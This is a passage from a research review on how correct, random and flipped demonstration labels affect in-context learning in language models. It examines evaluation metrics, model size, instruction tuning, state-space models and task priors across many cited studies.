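where each term is the model's score in that condition. Suppose a model scores 70% with gold labels and 65% with random ones. If its zero-shot score is 45%, GLER is 5/25 = 0.20, so correct labels account for a fifth of the gain from demonstrations. If its zero-shot score is 62%, GLER is 5/8 = 0.63. The labels cost the model five points both times.

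When Min and colleagues wrote that MetaICL kept 92% of its improvement with every label wrong, they were reporting 1 minus this ratio, with wrong labels in place of random ones. Both sides' results therefore depend on the zero-shot score, which is partly the experimenter's choice. In the experiments by Long and colleagues, five demonstrations improved ChatGPT's score by 18 points over a plain instruction, but not at all over an instruction that listed the permitted labels. GLER has no meaningful value against the second baseline because there is no gain to divide by.

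How unusable answers are counted can also change the baseline. Without demonstrations, 12.9% of the answers Krishna Kumar collected on AG News matched no label, and accuracy on the rest was 76.0%. Counting the unusable answers as errors would lower accuracy to about 66% and make demonstrations appear to help much more.

Yoo and colleagues clip GLER, replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The next table applies their formula to GPT-J's accuracies.

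| Dataset | Zero-shot | Random | Gold | Ratio | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 30.5 | 48.0 | 57.9 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| TREC | 21.6 | 28.1 | 49.2 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| SST-2 | 75.5 | 53.6 | 90.3 | 2.48 | 1 |
| RTE | 52.7 | 51.1 | 53.7 | 2.64 | 1 |
| MRPC | 68.4 | 43.5 | 59.7 | −1.87 | 0 |
| Forum posts | 89.5 | 64.0 | 80.5 | −1.83 | 0 |

A ratio above 1 means that random labels did worse than no demonstrations. Clipping gives SST-2 and RTE the same value, although random labels lowered the score by 37 points on SST-2 and by under 3 on RTE. The ratios clipped to zero are more misleading, because they suggest that correct labels have no effect. On MRPC and the forum posts, random labels lowered the score by 16 points, but the denominator is negative because even gold demonstrations did worse than none. Yoo and colleagues found the highest label sensitivity on the forum posts.

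When gold and zero-shot scores are close, a small change in either can greatly change the clipped ratio. On RTE, the two scores differ by one point, while gold accuracy had a standard deviation of five points across the five draws of demonstrations. If gold accuracy had averaged 1.5 points lower, the denominator would have been negative and the clipped ratio would have been 0 instead of 1.

The order of calculation also matters. Averaging GPT-J's scores over the 17 datasets before taking the ratio gives 0.91. Taking the ratio for each dataset, clipping it and then averaging gives 0.53. Publishing the three scores themselves is safer, because readers can then calculate any ratio they want.

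### Changes that never reach the answer

In a two-label task, if the probability of the correct label falls from 0.95 to 0.65, accuracy doesn't change, but the log likelihood drops by ln(0.95/0.65) ≈ 0.38. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 makes the answer wrong but lowers the log likelihood by only 0.04.

Pan and colleagues, who looked only at accuracy, described the gap between random and gold labels as insignificant for small models. Kossen and colleagues object that there is a clear gap in probabilities for small models too. Both descriptions can be accurate because they refer to different measures.

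Whether a change in confidence means that labels matter depends on how the model's output is used. Someone who needs only the model's chosen label is unaffected if its confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.65. But if a website automatically removes posts that the model is at least 90% sure are hateful and sends the rest to a moderator, the same fall means that a moderator reviews the post instead. Any reliable change, however small, counts against Kossen and colleagues' null hypothesis.

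Researchers can also decide beforehand how large a change must be to count. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) tested models on physics problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail, and set the threshold at a fall of 0.5 in log probability, which divides the probability by about 1.65. In one kinetic energy problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the correct answer whether the laboratory floor measured 10 or 80 square metres, but its log probability for that answer fell by 1.03. By this standard, Qwen was sensitive on half of the 140 groups of problems, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23%.

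The fall from 0.95 to 0.65 would not meet the 0.5 threshold. In Kossen and colleagues' results for SST-2, the average loss for LLaMA-2 70B (0.51) would just meet it, and the average loss for LLaMA-2 13B (0.41) would not. But Mishra and colleagues measured the largest drop within each group of four prompts, not an average, so there is no reason to use 0.5 for labels. Label studies could still borrow the practice of fixing a threshold in advance.

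A few extreme cases can dominate average log likelihood, a weakness that accuracy lacks. Five of the 140 groups in the physics study restated a quantity in equivalent units, such as 200 W and 0.2 kW. Log likelihood fell by an average of 9.0 in these five groups, which accounted for almost a quarter of the total drop across all 140. A large average drop can therefore come from small drops on many answers or very large drops on a few.

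Scoring by thresholds can also make a gradual change look abrupt. If the correct label has a similar probability on many inputs, a few more wrong labels in the demonstrations may push all those probabilities below one half together, and accuracy will suddenly drop. But some abrupt changes are real. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that small models trained on addition with different random seeds fell into separate clusters of good and bad performance, and the clusters remained under a continuous measure. Plotting accuracy alongside a continuous measure is an obvious way to check whether a jump comes from the threshold.

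*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to finding the parts of a model that affect its answers, generally recommends continuous measures, especially for exploration. It also accepts accuracy for confirming a result, since people often care whether the model answers correctly. The same approach would suit label experiments.

The choice of measure also affects whether researchers conclude that demonstrations can override a model's prior. Kossen and colleagues flipped the labels in demonstrations and found accuracies well above guessing when they scored answers against the flipped rule, which suggests that the demonstrations overrode the prior. But the models were less certain than with gold labels. On SST-2, the entropy of LLaMA-2 7B's predictions was 0.52 higher, when the maximum for two labels is 0.69. This gap levelled off as the number of demonstrations grew, so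 the researchers concluded that the models could not fully overcome the prior. That standard is demanding, since a model that gives the flipped answer nearly every time, even with less confidence, has overridden its prior for most practical purposes.

### Models with nothing to lose

Tasks on which a model is only guessing also distort averages, because wrong labels can't lower its score on them. If a model guesses on half of its datasets and loses 10 points on each of the others, its average loss is 5 points, although its loss on each dataset is either 0 or 10.

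This is why Min and colleagues gave less weight to GPT-J with the direct method and, according to a footnote, treated GPT-2 and the smaller fairseq model the same way. This was a reasonable way to interpret weak models, but readers can't learn from it how large the loss is when a model can do the task.

Yoo and colleagues found a link between difficulty and label sensitivity that shows roughly how large the problem is. With gold labels, GPT-J scored within four points of 50% on RTE, WNLI and MQP, which all have two labels. Random labels lowered its score on these datasets by an average of 1.2 points. On the 13 other datasets with usable figures, the average loss was 22.8 points. Yoo and colleagues later restricted several experiments to eight datasets with high performance relative to guessing, but these still included RTE and MQP, where GPT-J scored 54% and 51%.

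The correlation between label correctness and accuracy does not show how much accuracy changes. It measures how closely the points follow a line, while label sensitivity measures how steep the line is. Yoo and colleagues report correlations above 0.9 for most tasks with GPT-J. On MQP, the correlation is 0.92, but accuracy rose only from 44.9% with every label wrong to 50.9% with every label right. On SST-2, the correlation is 0.95 and accuracy rose by 41 points.

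Kossen and colleagues excluded tasks where performance was near chance, but which tasks those are depends on how chance is defined. GPT-J's 78% on ethos-race is far above the 50% expected from random guessing, but no better than always choosing the more common label. The second baseline is the fairer comparison.

This check is still needed with better models, because researchers also give them harder questions. GPT-4.1's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of extremely difficult questions, was only 3.8% without the pseudo-words used by Zhang and colleagues. The model looked very stable when they were added because its accuracy could not fall much further.

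### An override rate that has to be zero

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, which Krishna Kumar published in November 2025, shows how the choice of measure can determine a result before the experiment begins. The study asks whether flipped demonstrations can make a model use a familiar label in the opposite sense. It tests eight models, with 1 to 12 billion weights each, on eight tasks, using up to eight demonstrations per prompt. Its main result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model on every task. Krishna Kumar concludes from this that these models cannot remap their labels.

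Write y for the true label, f(y) for the label that the flipped rule assigns, and p for the model's prediction. Krishna Kumar defines the override rate as the probability that

p = y and p = f(y).

Because f swaps or rotates the labels, y and f(y) always differ, so no prediction can equal both. For a favourable review, y is "positive" and f(y) is "negative". A model scores zero on this measure whether it follows the flipped rule perfectly, ignores the demonstrations or guesses.

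The reported zero therefore follows from the definition and would have been the same for any model. In the introduction, Krishna Kumar instead describes the rate as counting predictions that are correct under the flipped rule. That is a useful measure, and the paper reports it as "prompt alignment". It was 52.6% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on SST-2 with eight demonstrations.

Krishna Kumar also finds that models follow the flipped rule more often only when their accuracy falls. In a two-label task this is true by definition too, because every usable answer matches either the true label or the flipped one, so one share must fall as the other rises.

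The table shows more of the paper's results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in percent. The last four columns give results with eight demonstrations. On QQP, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and on SNLI it judges how two sentences are related.

| Dataset (labels) | Zero-shot | Accuracy, gold | Accuracy, flipped | Follows flipped rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (2) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 | 52.6 | 0 |
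| QQP (2) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 | 28.4 | 0 |
| SNLI (3) | 60.2 | 74.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 | 22.3 |
| AG News (4) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 | 20.8 | 35.3 |

On SST-2, flipping the labels lowered accuracy by 45 points, so correct labels matter for accuracy there. On QQP, it lowered accuracy by only 7 points, and the model still scored 31 points above zero-shot with every label wrong. Replacing random labels with flipped ones in the GLER formula gives 0.18 for QQP and 21.5 for SST-2, which is clipped to 1. On AG News, over a third of the answers matched neither the true label nor the flipped one, so the model was not just choosing between its prior and the new rule.

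The model might have reached 52.6% accuracy on SST-2 by giving almost every review the same label, by guessing, or by following the flipped rule with some sets of demonstrations and its prior with others. Accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, but macro-F1 and the model's probabilities could help.

None of the eight models came close to reversing all its answers, which is evidence that the prior is hard to overcome with eight demonstrations. But some models reversed part of their answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, without instruction training, scored 37.4% on SST-2 with eight flipped demonstrations, so it followed the flipped rule for 62.6% of reviews. Giving the same answer every time can't explain this, because that would score about 50% on such a balanced dataset. The model's accuracy was 66.4% with four flipped demonstrations and was still falling at eight, where the study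 stopped.

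## The effect of model size, number of examples and instruction tuning

Eight flipped demonstrations weren't enough to make Llama 3.1 8B reverse all its answers, but its accuracy was still falling when the study ended. In 2023, Wei and colleagues used 16 flipped demonstrations per label and tested models with up to 540 billion weights. Some of these models adopted the flipped rule, and they concluded that models become able to override the prior as they get larger. Kossen and colleagues disputed this. In their experiments, smaller models also shifted towards the flipped rule, and large ones never followed it as confidently as the normal one.

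### Flipped labels in five model families

Wei and colleagues tested 18 models. The four GPT-3 models have 350 million to 175 billion weights. Google's PaLM has versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, and Flan-PaLM is the same three models after further training on instructions. They also tested two other OpenAI families, InstructGPT, also trained on instructions, and Codex, designed for writing code. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the models in these two families, so the researchers assumed their order by size.

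The experiments used seven datasets with 100 test items each and new demonstrations for every item. The flipping experiment left out TREC, which has six labels, and also left out RTE for PaLM because the prompts were too long. It flipped a growing share of the demonstration labels but kept the test answers the same, so a model that scored 80% with no labels flipped would score 20% if it reversed every answer.

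When every label in the demonstrations was flipped, the accuracy of the InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. That is 84% of the drop that a complete reversal of its answers would have caused (to 9.7%). PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. No GPT-3 or Flan-PaLM model fell clearly below 50%.

The researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost a lot. On RTE, with eight demonstrations per label, the two smaller PaLM models scored close to chance and the largest did much better. The largest Codex model scored over 80% on RTE and on a hate speech dataset, where the two smaller ones scored at chance. But even small models learned the arbitrary labels on easier tasks such as SST-2.

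Arbitrary labels were almost always easier to learn than flipped ones. The largest difference was 74 points, for the mid-sized InstructGPT model text-curie-001 on SST-2. That model could learn a new relation from 32 demonstrations, but not one that contradicted its prior. A model that fails to follow flipped labels may therefore still be able to learn from labels.

### What counts as a large model

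GPT-3's largest version has 175 billion weights, but Wei and colleagues class it as "small" because it behaves like the smaller GPT-3 models. This makes their conclusion that only large models flip partly circular, since a model can be classed as small because it doesn't flip.

Krishna Kumar cites the same study as showing that models of GPT-3's size can eventually adopt inverted labels, but the GPT-3 models did the opposite.

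GPT-3 may also have failed to flip its answers simply because it couldn't do some of the tasks. On QQP and RTE, its largest version did no better than guessing even with gold labels, whereas the largest InstructGPT and Codex models scored over 80%. Including such tasks pulls GPT-3's average towards 50%. On SUBJ, which involves classifying sentences as subjective or objective, flipped labels lowered accuracy for all the models, including the small ones. Wei and colleagues don't know why. Perhaps models have only a weak prior about those two labels.

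A test with numbers instead of text also suggests that size isn't the only explanation. Each input was a list of whole numbers, and its label depended on whether a hidden weighted sum of them exceeded a threshold. The largest Codex model did better than chance on lists of up to 64 numbers, while the smaller Codex models fell to chance at about 16. But size made little difference among the PaLM models, and the researchers concluded that some other factor must be involved.

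The evidence that size matters is better when the models come from one family and have had similar training. Pan and colleagues found that larger models learned arbitrary labels better, and Gao and Gao found that larger Qwen3 models followed swapped labels more strongly. These results support a trend within a family, but they don't establish a fixed number of weights above which models can follow swapped labels.

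Liu also reports that identical labels had a stronger effect in larger models. But accuracy with identical labels was already zero in the smallest models, so the gap grew mainly because larger models did better with balanced labels.

### Smaller models that shift

Kossen and colleagues flipped the labels for models with 7 to 70 billion weights and averaged the results over 100 sets of demonstrations. The smaller models shifted towards the flipped rule, contrary to the claim that smaller models ignore flipped labels.

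The smallest LLaMA-2 model has one twenty-fifth as many weights as the largest GPT-3 model, but it was given up to 140 demonstrations on SST-2, compared with 32 in the earlier study. LLaMA-2 was also released three years after GPT-3 and trained on several times as much text. Either difference could explain why its predictions shifted.

The objection about large models concerns their confidence. The table shows how much higher entropy was with flipped labels than with gold labels at the longest prompts, extending the earlier SST-2 figure for LLaMA-2 7B to more models and tasks. The maximum entropy with four labels, as in AG News, is 1.39.

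| Model | SST-2 | Financial news | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

On SST-2, the gap was much smaller for the largest LLaMA-2 model than for the other two, but on AG News it grew with model size. Larger models are therefore not consistently closer to full confidence in the flipped rule. Part of the growth on AG News may come from larger models being more certain with gold labels.

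Kossen and colleagues also tried telling the models in the prompt that the labels were flipped. This helped when there were few demonstrations but made no difference once there were many. With "A" and "B" as labels, the models learned more slowly than with gold labels but faster than with flipped ones, and it didn't matter which letter stood for which class. Both studies therefore found the same order of difficulty for the three kinds of label, though they disagree about whether models can override the prior.

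### Where label sensitivity levels off

Yoo and colleagues compared five models, from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) to GPT-3 (175 billion). Sensitivity to wrong labels rose with model size up to GPT-J (6 billion) and then levelled off, while accuracy with gold labels kept rising. The researchers had suspected that larger models might be less sensitive, because they have more prior knowledge to use.

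If accuracy with gold labels rises and the slope stays the same, accuracy with wrong labels must rise too. So the models with more than 6 billion weights probably kept more of their prior, as the researchers suspected, although their higher accuracy with gold labels also left more room for a drop.

The levelling-off is also consistent with GPT-3's failure to flip its answers. If a model scores 90% with gold labels on a two-label task and wrong labels reduce it to guessing, its sensitivity is about 0.4 points of accuracy per percentage point of wrong labels. If wrong labels make it reverse its answers completely, its accuracy falls to 10% and its sensitivity is about 0.8. The sensitivity of a family of models that never reverses therefore can't rise far above 0.4. Text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, a sensitivity of 0.68, so the plateau was not a limit for language models in general.

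Adding demonstrations had a more consistent effect. Sensitivity, GLER and accuracy with gold labels all rose as Yoo and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 1 to 16. They attribute the rise in sensitivity to the improved accuracy with gold labels.

### A theory of why larger models pick up more noise

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer a mathematical explanation for why larger models are more sensitive. They study a very simple model that has one attention layer and predicts numbers instead of words. In each training task, the correct answer is a weighted sum of the input's features. The weights change from task to task, so the model has to work them out from the demonstrations.

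"Size" here means rank, written r, which is the number of independent directions in the input that the model can use. Shi and colleagues prove that the best model of rank r keeps the r directions along which the inputs vary most and ignores the rest. If its training prompts were long, its average squared error on a new task is approximately

A + (1/M) × [(r + 1)S + rA + rσ²],

where M is the number of demonstrations, S is the strength of the part of the rule that the model's directions cover, A is the strength of the part they miss, and σ² is the amount of noise in the labels. A larger r makes A smaller, which helps. But it also multiplies the noise, which hurts.

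Suppose the rule depends only on the first four directions and has a total strength of 1. A model with r = 4 and one with r = 12 both cover it completely. With 16 demonstrations, the larger model's extra error is about

(12 − 4)/16 × (1 + σ²),

or 0.5 with clean labels and 1.0 when σ² = 1. The eight additional directions have nothing to do with the rule. In a small sample, though, the labels will correlate slightly with them by chance, and the larger model treats these accidents as part of the rule. Noisy labels produce more such accidents. If the rule did depend on the additional directions, the larger model could still do better overall.

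A second proof concerns a two-layer model whose size is measured by its number of attention heads. The label depends on whether two hidden features agree. If two of eight features matter for the task, the noise that enters a model with four heads has half the squared magnitude of the noise that enters one with eight.

This explains why scattered errors could hurt larger models more, but it fits the label experiments less well. The noise in the theory is centred on the right answer, so it averages out as M grows. But Kossen and colleagues found that random labels did more damage in longer prompts. Random class labels carry no information about the right answer on average, so they don't average out to it.

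Flipped labels fit this explanation even less well, although Shi and colleagues treat them as an increase in noise. The one-layer model's prediction is proportional to the labels in the demonstrations, so flipping the sign of every label exactly reverses every prediction, whatever the model's rank. A small model would therefore flip as completely as a large one. Neither has a prior for the demonstrations to override, because a rule and its reverse were equally common in training.

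Their experiments used base and chat versions of Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on five two-label tasks with 16 demonstrations. As the share of flipped labels grew, the large models lost more accuracy than the small ones, whose accuracy stayed fairly level and rarely fell below chance. Kossen and colleagues got the smaller LLaMA-2 models to change their predictions by using more demonstrations, so the number of demonstrations probably explains part of the disagreement about small models.

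### Whether more demonstrations can overcome the prior

Long prompts are the obvious way to test whether a model's prior is permanent or only strong. Kossen and colleagues inferred that the prior was permanent because the models' confidence in the flipped rule stopped rising with more demonstrations. But they had already filled the models' context windows, so they couldn't test hundreds more.

Later models accept much longer prompts, which allowed Agarwal and colleagues to test flipped labels with very large numbers of demonstrations in a 2024 study. Later papers cite this study for different conclusions. Liu cites it as showing that prompts with this many demonstrations can overcome a model's biases, while Krishna Kumar cites it as showing that smaller models struggle even with hundreds of examples. Both can be true if the number of demonstrations a model needs depends on its size.

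Bigelow and colleagues used the same flipped-sentiment task, with financial news and three labels. The model eventually gave the flipped labels, but it needed substantially more demonstrations than it did to adopt a personality. Their formula, in which evidence grows more slowly than the number of demonstrations, predicted the model's probabilities well (a correlation of 0.96 on held-out data). They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same model that did not reverse its answers after Krishna Kumar's eight demonstrations.

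The formula shows how a stronger prior could look like an inability to flip. Suppose again that one flipped label multiplies the odds of the flipped rule by 9, but that evidence grows only with the square root of the number of demonstrations. A model with a prior of 99 to 1 against the flipped rule then needs five demonstrations to overcome it. A model with a prior of 9,801 to 1, which is 99 squared, needs 18. In an experiment that stops at eight, the second model would seem unable to flip, although it differs from the first only in how much evidence it needs.

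Size also affected how many examples models needed in the personality tasks. Llama 3.1 70B began to match the personality after a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more. Bigelow and colleagues don't report the same comparison for flipped labels.

More demonstrations do not remove every effect of misleading labels. When Liu increased the number of identically labelled demonstrations from eight to 16, Pythia-1B's accuracy on the class missing from the labels stayed at 0%. That is weak evidence about long prompts, because the model also did worse with 16 balanced demonstrations than with eight.

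### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. PaLM and Flan-PaLM differ in little else, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of its effect. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, Flan-PaLM 8B beat PaLM 8B by 9.6 points on average and nearly matched PaLM 62B, though it gained 28 points on SST-2 and lost 23 on SUBJ. With flipped labels, Flan-PaLM followed the demonstrations less than PaLM did at every size. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves learning from labels but increases reliance on prior knowledge even more.

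Yet instruction tuning doesn't always stop models from flipping. Text-davinci-002 is also trained on instructions, and it flipped further than any PaLM model. Wei and colleagues avoided measuring the effect of this training by comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3, because they couldn't tell whether the two families shared the same base models. The content of the training may matter more. Flan-PaLM's training tasks used labels in ordinary language, so a model could do well on them by relying on what the label words usually mean.

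*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) tests this idea by training models further on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so that the models have to infer the labels' meaning from the demonstrations. After this training, models of every tested size were much better at following flipped labels than models with instruction tuning alone. The training included no flipped labels, so the models had not practised the test. Their size also stayed the same, so training alone can change this ability.

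Most other comparisons also indicate that instruction tuning strengthens the prior. Krishna Kumar found that flipped demonstrations on SST-2 had a larger effect on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B than on the instruction-tuned version. Shi and colleagues found that flipped labels affected the base Llama models at least as much as the chat models. The Falcon models' entropies are inconclusive, since instruction tuning widened the gap on SST-2 but narrowed it on AG News for the smaller model.

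Using a chat template can also change the result. Chat models normally receive text in a template that marks which parts come from the user and which from the model. Liu tested instruction-trained models without this template, and prompts with balanced labels beat prompts with identical labels by 52 to 87 points. With the template, the gap for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was only 18 points, though the template's benefit varied between model families. Experimenters who omit the template may therefore overestimate how much misleading labels affect a chat model in ordinary use.

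Training a model on flipped examples is more reliable than putting them in the prompt. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) uses a task that asks a model whether a list of movements leads back to the starting point. When "yes" and "no" swapped meanings, demonstrations alone worked very badly. Training on flipped examples worked much better, and combining training with demonstrations worked best. This task is harder than judging a review because the model has to trace the route before it can reverse the answer.

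### State-space models

Almost all the models discussed so far are transformers, which can draw on every earlier word in the prompt at each step. A state-space model compresses the earlier text into a summary of limited size, which might make it harder to use the details of individual demonstrations. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (October 2025) compares three transformers, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba2) and two hybrids (Hymba and Zamba2), all with roughly a billion weights.

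When the demonstrations had flipped labels and answers were scored against those flipped labels, demonstrations raised every model's score above its zero-shot level. The gain grew with the number of demonstrations and was largest in models with attention layers. Mamba2 and Zamba2 also improved, although demonstrations with gold labels had barely helped them. The paper concludes that all these models can learn new associations from a prompt.

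A gain over zero-shot is not enough to support that conclusion. A model that classifies 70% of reviews correctly without demonstrations scores only 30% against the flipped rule. If flipped demonstrations reduce it to guessing, its score rises to 50%, a gain of 20 points, even though it has learned nothing. Mamba2 and Zamba2 did much worse when all the labels were wrong, so their gains under flipped scoring may be the same drop in accuracy measured against the flipped labels. A score clearly above chance would be better evidence that they had learned the rule.

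The results show that models with only about a billion weights respond strongly to wrong labels. Even if these models did not adopt the new rule, their response is hard to reconcile with the claim that small models barely change their predictions.

### A reasoning model

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) repeats the flipped-label test on DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations per label from SST-2 and no instructions. The table gives accuracy against the true labels on 100 reviews and the average length of the reasoning in tokens (words or parts of words).

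| Wrong labels | Accuracy | Length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 407 |
| 25% | 94% | 769 |
| 50% | 74% | 1,542 |
| 75% | 30% | 2,412 |
| 100% | 6% | 1,184 |

R1 reversed its answers almost completely. A line fitted to these accuracies gives a label sensitivity of 0.99, compared with 0.38 for GPT-J on the same dataset, although GPT-J had half as many demonstrations. R1 has had much training beyond predicting text, so its result is further evidence that such training doesn't necessarily make a model keep relying on its prior.

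The reasoning was longest when three quarters of the labels were wrong, probably because no simple rule fitted all the demonstrations. In one case, R1 checked whether the labels were reversed, found exceptions, and eventually settled on the rule that a review was "positive" if it contained an even number of "e"s. Wrong labels can therefore lead a reasoning model to invent an irrelevant rule, as well as push it towards the flipped one.

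This is a single familiar task with 100 test items, so it can't show how R1 would respond to flipped labels in general. A search found no flipped-label or random-label tests on the strongest models of 2026. The 2026 experiments by Liu and by Gao and Gao used models with at most 8 billion weights.

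## The effect of the task and of which examples are shown

DeepSeek-R1 reversed its answers on film reviews, which are common in the training data of any large model. Wrong labels should do more harm on an unfamiliar task. In the earlier worked example, the model started with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the usual mapping, and after eight correct and eight wrong labels it gave the right answer a probability of 89%. If it started at 1 to 1 instead, with no information about which label means what, the same 16 labels would leave the odds at 1 to 1, and it could only guess. With 16 correct labels, the probability would be 90% from either starting point.

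This suggests ordering tasks from the weakest model prior to the strongest, starting with tasks the model must learn entirely from the labels and ending with those where it only has to identify which task the user wants.

### Tasks without a prior

Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, trained small two-layer transformers from scratch, so the models had no prior training on language or facts about the world. Each prompt contained points from two overlapping clouds, labelled 0 and 1, and the model had to identify which cloud a new point came from. The clouds' location and the direction from one to the other changed with every prompt. The models reached 78.3% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for a calculation based on the true clouds. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 49.6%.

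This task is an extreme case, because no method could average better than 50% on it without informative labels. Each labelling and its reverse were equally common in training, so even a model that found the two clusters would need the labels to know which one is called 0. Chaudhry and Gadkari take the drop as evidence that the model doesn't simply sort the points into clusters, but the drop would have happened either way.

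The closest equivalent in ordinary language is the test in which Kossen and colleagues asked models to tell two people's private messages apart.

### Annotation with a researcher's own definitions

Annotation for social science falls in the middle of the scale. A researcher defines each category in a codebook, then asks a model to sort texts by those definitions. The model can learn the usual meaning of "rally" from its training data, but not where this researcher draws the line between a rally and a protest. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* tests which of these three sources a model follows when they conflict. The codebooks cover US news reports of protests (8 categories), reports of political violence in Pakistan (12) and sentences from party manifestos (49).

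The first test used no demonstrations. The researchers moved every definition to a different label, so that the definition of a rally might appear under "march". They did this in ten ways and tested 1,000 documents per dataset. Mistral 7B chose the label whose new definition fit the text in 10.8% of protest reports, 12.9% of violence reports and 3.2% of manifesto sentences. Picking labels at random would give 12.5%, 8.3% and 2.0%, so the moved definitions had very little effect. The model kept to the original label in 56%, 21% and 30% of cases.

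The researchers then added demonstrations, choosing for each document the 8 to 20 training examples closest to it in meaning. They swapped two labels in these demonstrations, such as "assassination" and "terrorism", without changing the texts. The table shows how many points weighted F1 fell after the swap. Weighted F1 is like macro-F1, but common categories count for more. The prompts in the first column contained only demonstrations. Those in the second also listed the label names, and those in the third added the original definitions.

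| Model and dataset | Demonstrations only | With label names | With definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, manifestos | 12.7 | 8.0 | 8.6 |
| Mistral 7B, protests | 32.6 | 21.5 | 16.2 |
| Mistral 7B, violence | 37.4 | 35.0 | 31.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, manifestos | 14.9 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, protests | 31.4 | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, violence | 40.7 | 40.6 | 37.6 |

The results can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the two swapped labels apply to about 18% of the manifesto sentences, 51% of the violence reports and 87% of the protest reports. For Llama on protest reports, a bare list of label names prevented most of the damage, and the definitions added little. On violence reports, neither the list nor the definitions helped much. Even with the full definitions in the prompt, 79% of the reports that Llama had placed in one of the two swapped categories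 moved to the other.

There are at least two possible reasons. The violence prompts had the most demonstrations, 20, and on average three quarters of them carried the same label, so they gave strong and consistent evidence for the swap. It is also harder to tell from the words alone whether a political killing counts as assassination or terrorism. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

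Demonstrations could also teach a new scheme that definitions alone could not. When all the definitions had moved to the new scheme but the demonstrations kept the old labels, Mistral's weighted F1 against the new scheme was 2–3 out of 100. Relabelling the demonstrations to match raised it to 49–70. A researcher who revises a codebook but keeps the old examples in the prompt is therefore likely to get annotations that follow the old version.

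### Familiar tasks

Results on the most familiar tasks vary much more. Wrong labels on film reviews did not change one DeepSeek model's score but lowered GPT-J's by 37 points. A model with a strong prior can do well despite wrong labels, but it doesn't always.

In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a control that helps explain why. They gave models 32 demonstrations of sentiment classification from SST-2, each with an instruction to answer only "positive" or "negative". They then replaced the reviews in the demonstrations with neutral facts, such as that the sun rises in the east. Neither label fits these facts, so the pairs contained no information about sentiment. Most models still classified nearly all the test reviews correctly.

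Their main experiment lowered accuracy far more, even though every label was correct. They edited the reviews in the demonstrations to reverse the sentiment and updated the labels to match. For example, they changed a review whose writer could say that a film was wonderful so that the writer couldn't say so, and changed the label from "positive" to "negative". They did not edit the test reviews. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 100 runs.

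| Model | Zero-shot | Original reviews | All edited | All neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 98.2 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Llama 2 7B thus scored 40 points lower with 32 correct demonstrations than with none. Newer models were less affected. Accuracy fell to 83.2% for the smallest Gemma 4 model and 92.1% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model, while the largest models in both families stayed above 99%.

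Qiu and colleagues argue that a prompt full of negations makes reversal look like part of the rule, so the model applies it to ordinary reviews too. A simpler explanation may be that the model relies mainly on individual words. The prompt repeatedly pairs "wonderful" with "negative", almost as a prompt with flipped labels would. Larger models are probably better at taking the negation into account, which would explain why most of them lost less. Comparing the edited prompts with ones whose labels are actually flipped would be a good test of this explanation.

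The researchers also tested models on logic problems. They added distracting facts to the demonstrations and shuffled the premises, but kept the reasoning and answers correct. On hard problems, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below its zero-shot score of 53.0%. Qwen3.5 27B lost only half a percentage point.

These results complicate the comparison between correct and wrong labels because a model's performance with correct labels, which studies usually treat as the best case, depends on which examples are shown. If correctly labeled examples already mislead the model, changing their labels may appear to do little harm.

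### Demonstrations that resemble the test input

Most of the studies in this dispute drew demonstrations at random. But practitioners often choose examples that resemble the test input, which makes the labels matter more.

A simple vote shows why. Suppose that a task has two equally common labels, that the prompt contains nine demonstrations, and that the model picks the label most of them have. If the demonstrations are chosen at random, their labels give no information about the test input, so the vote is right half the time whether the labels are correct, random or flipped. Now suppose that the demonstrations are similar to the test input, and that each has a 70% chance of sharing its label, independently of the others. The vote is then right 90% of the time with correct labels, 50% with random labels and 10% with flipped labels.

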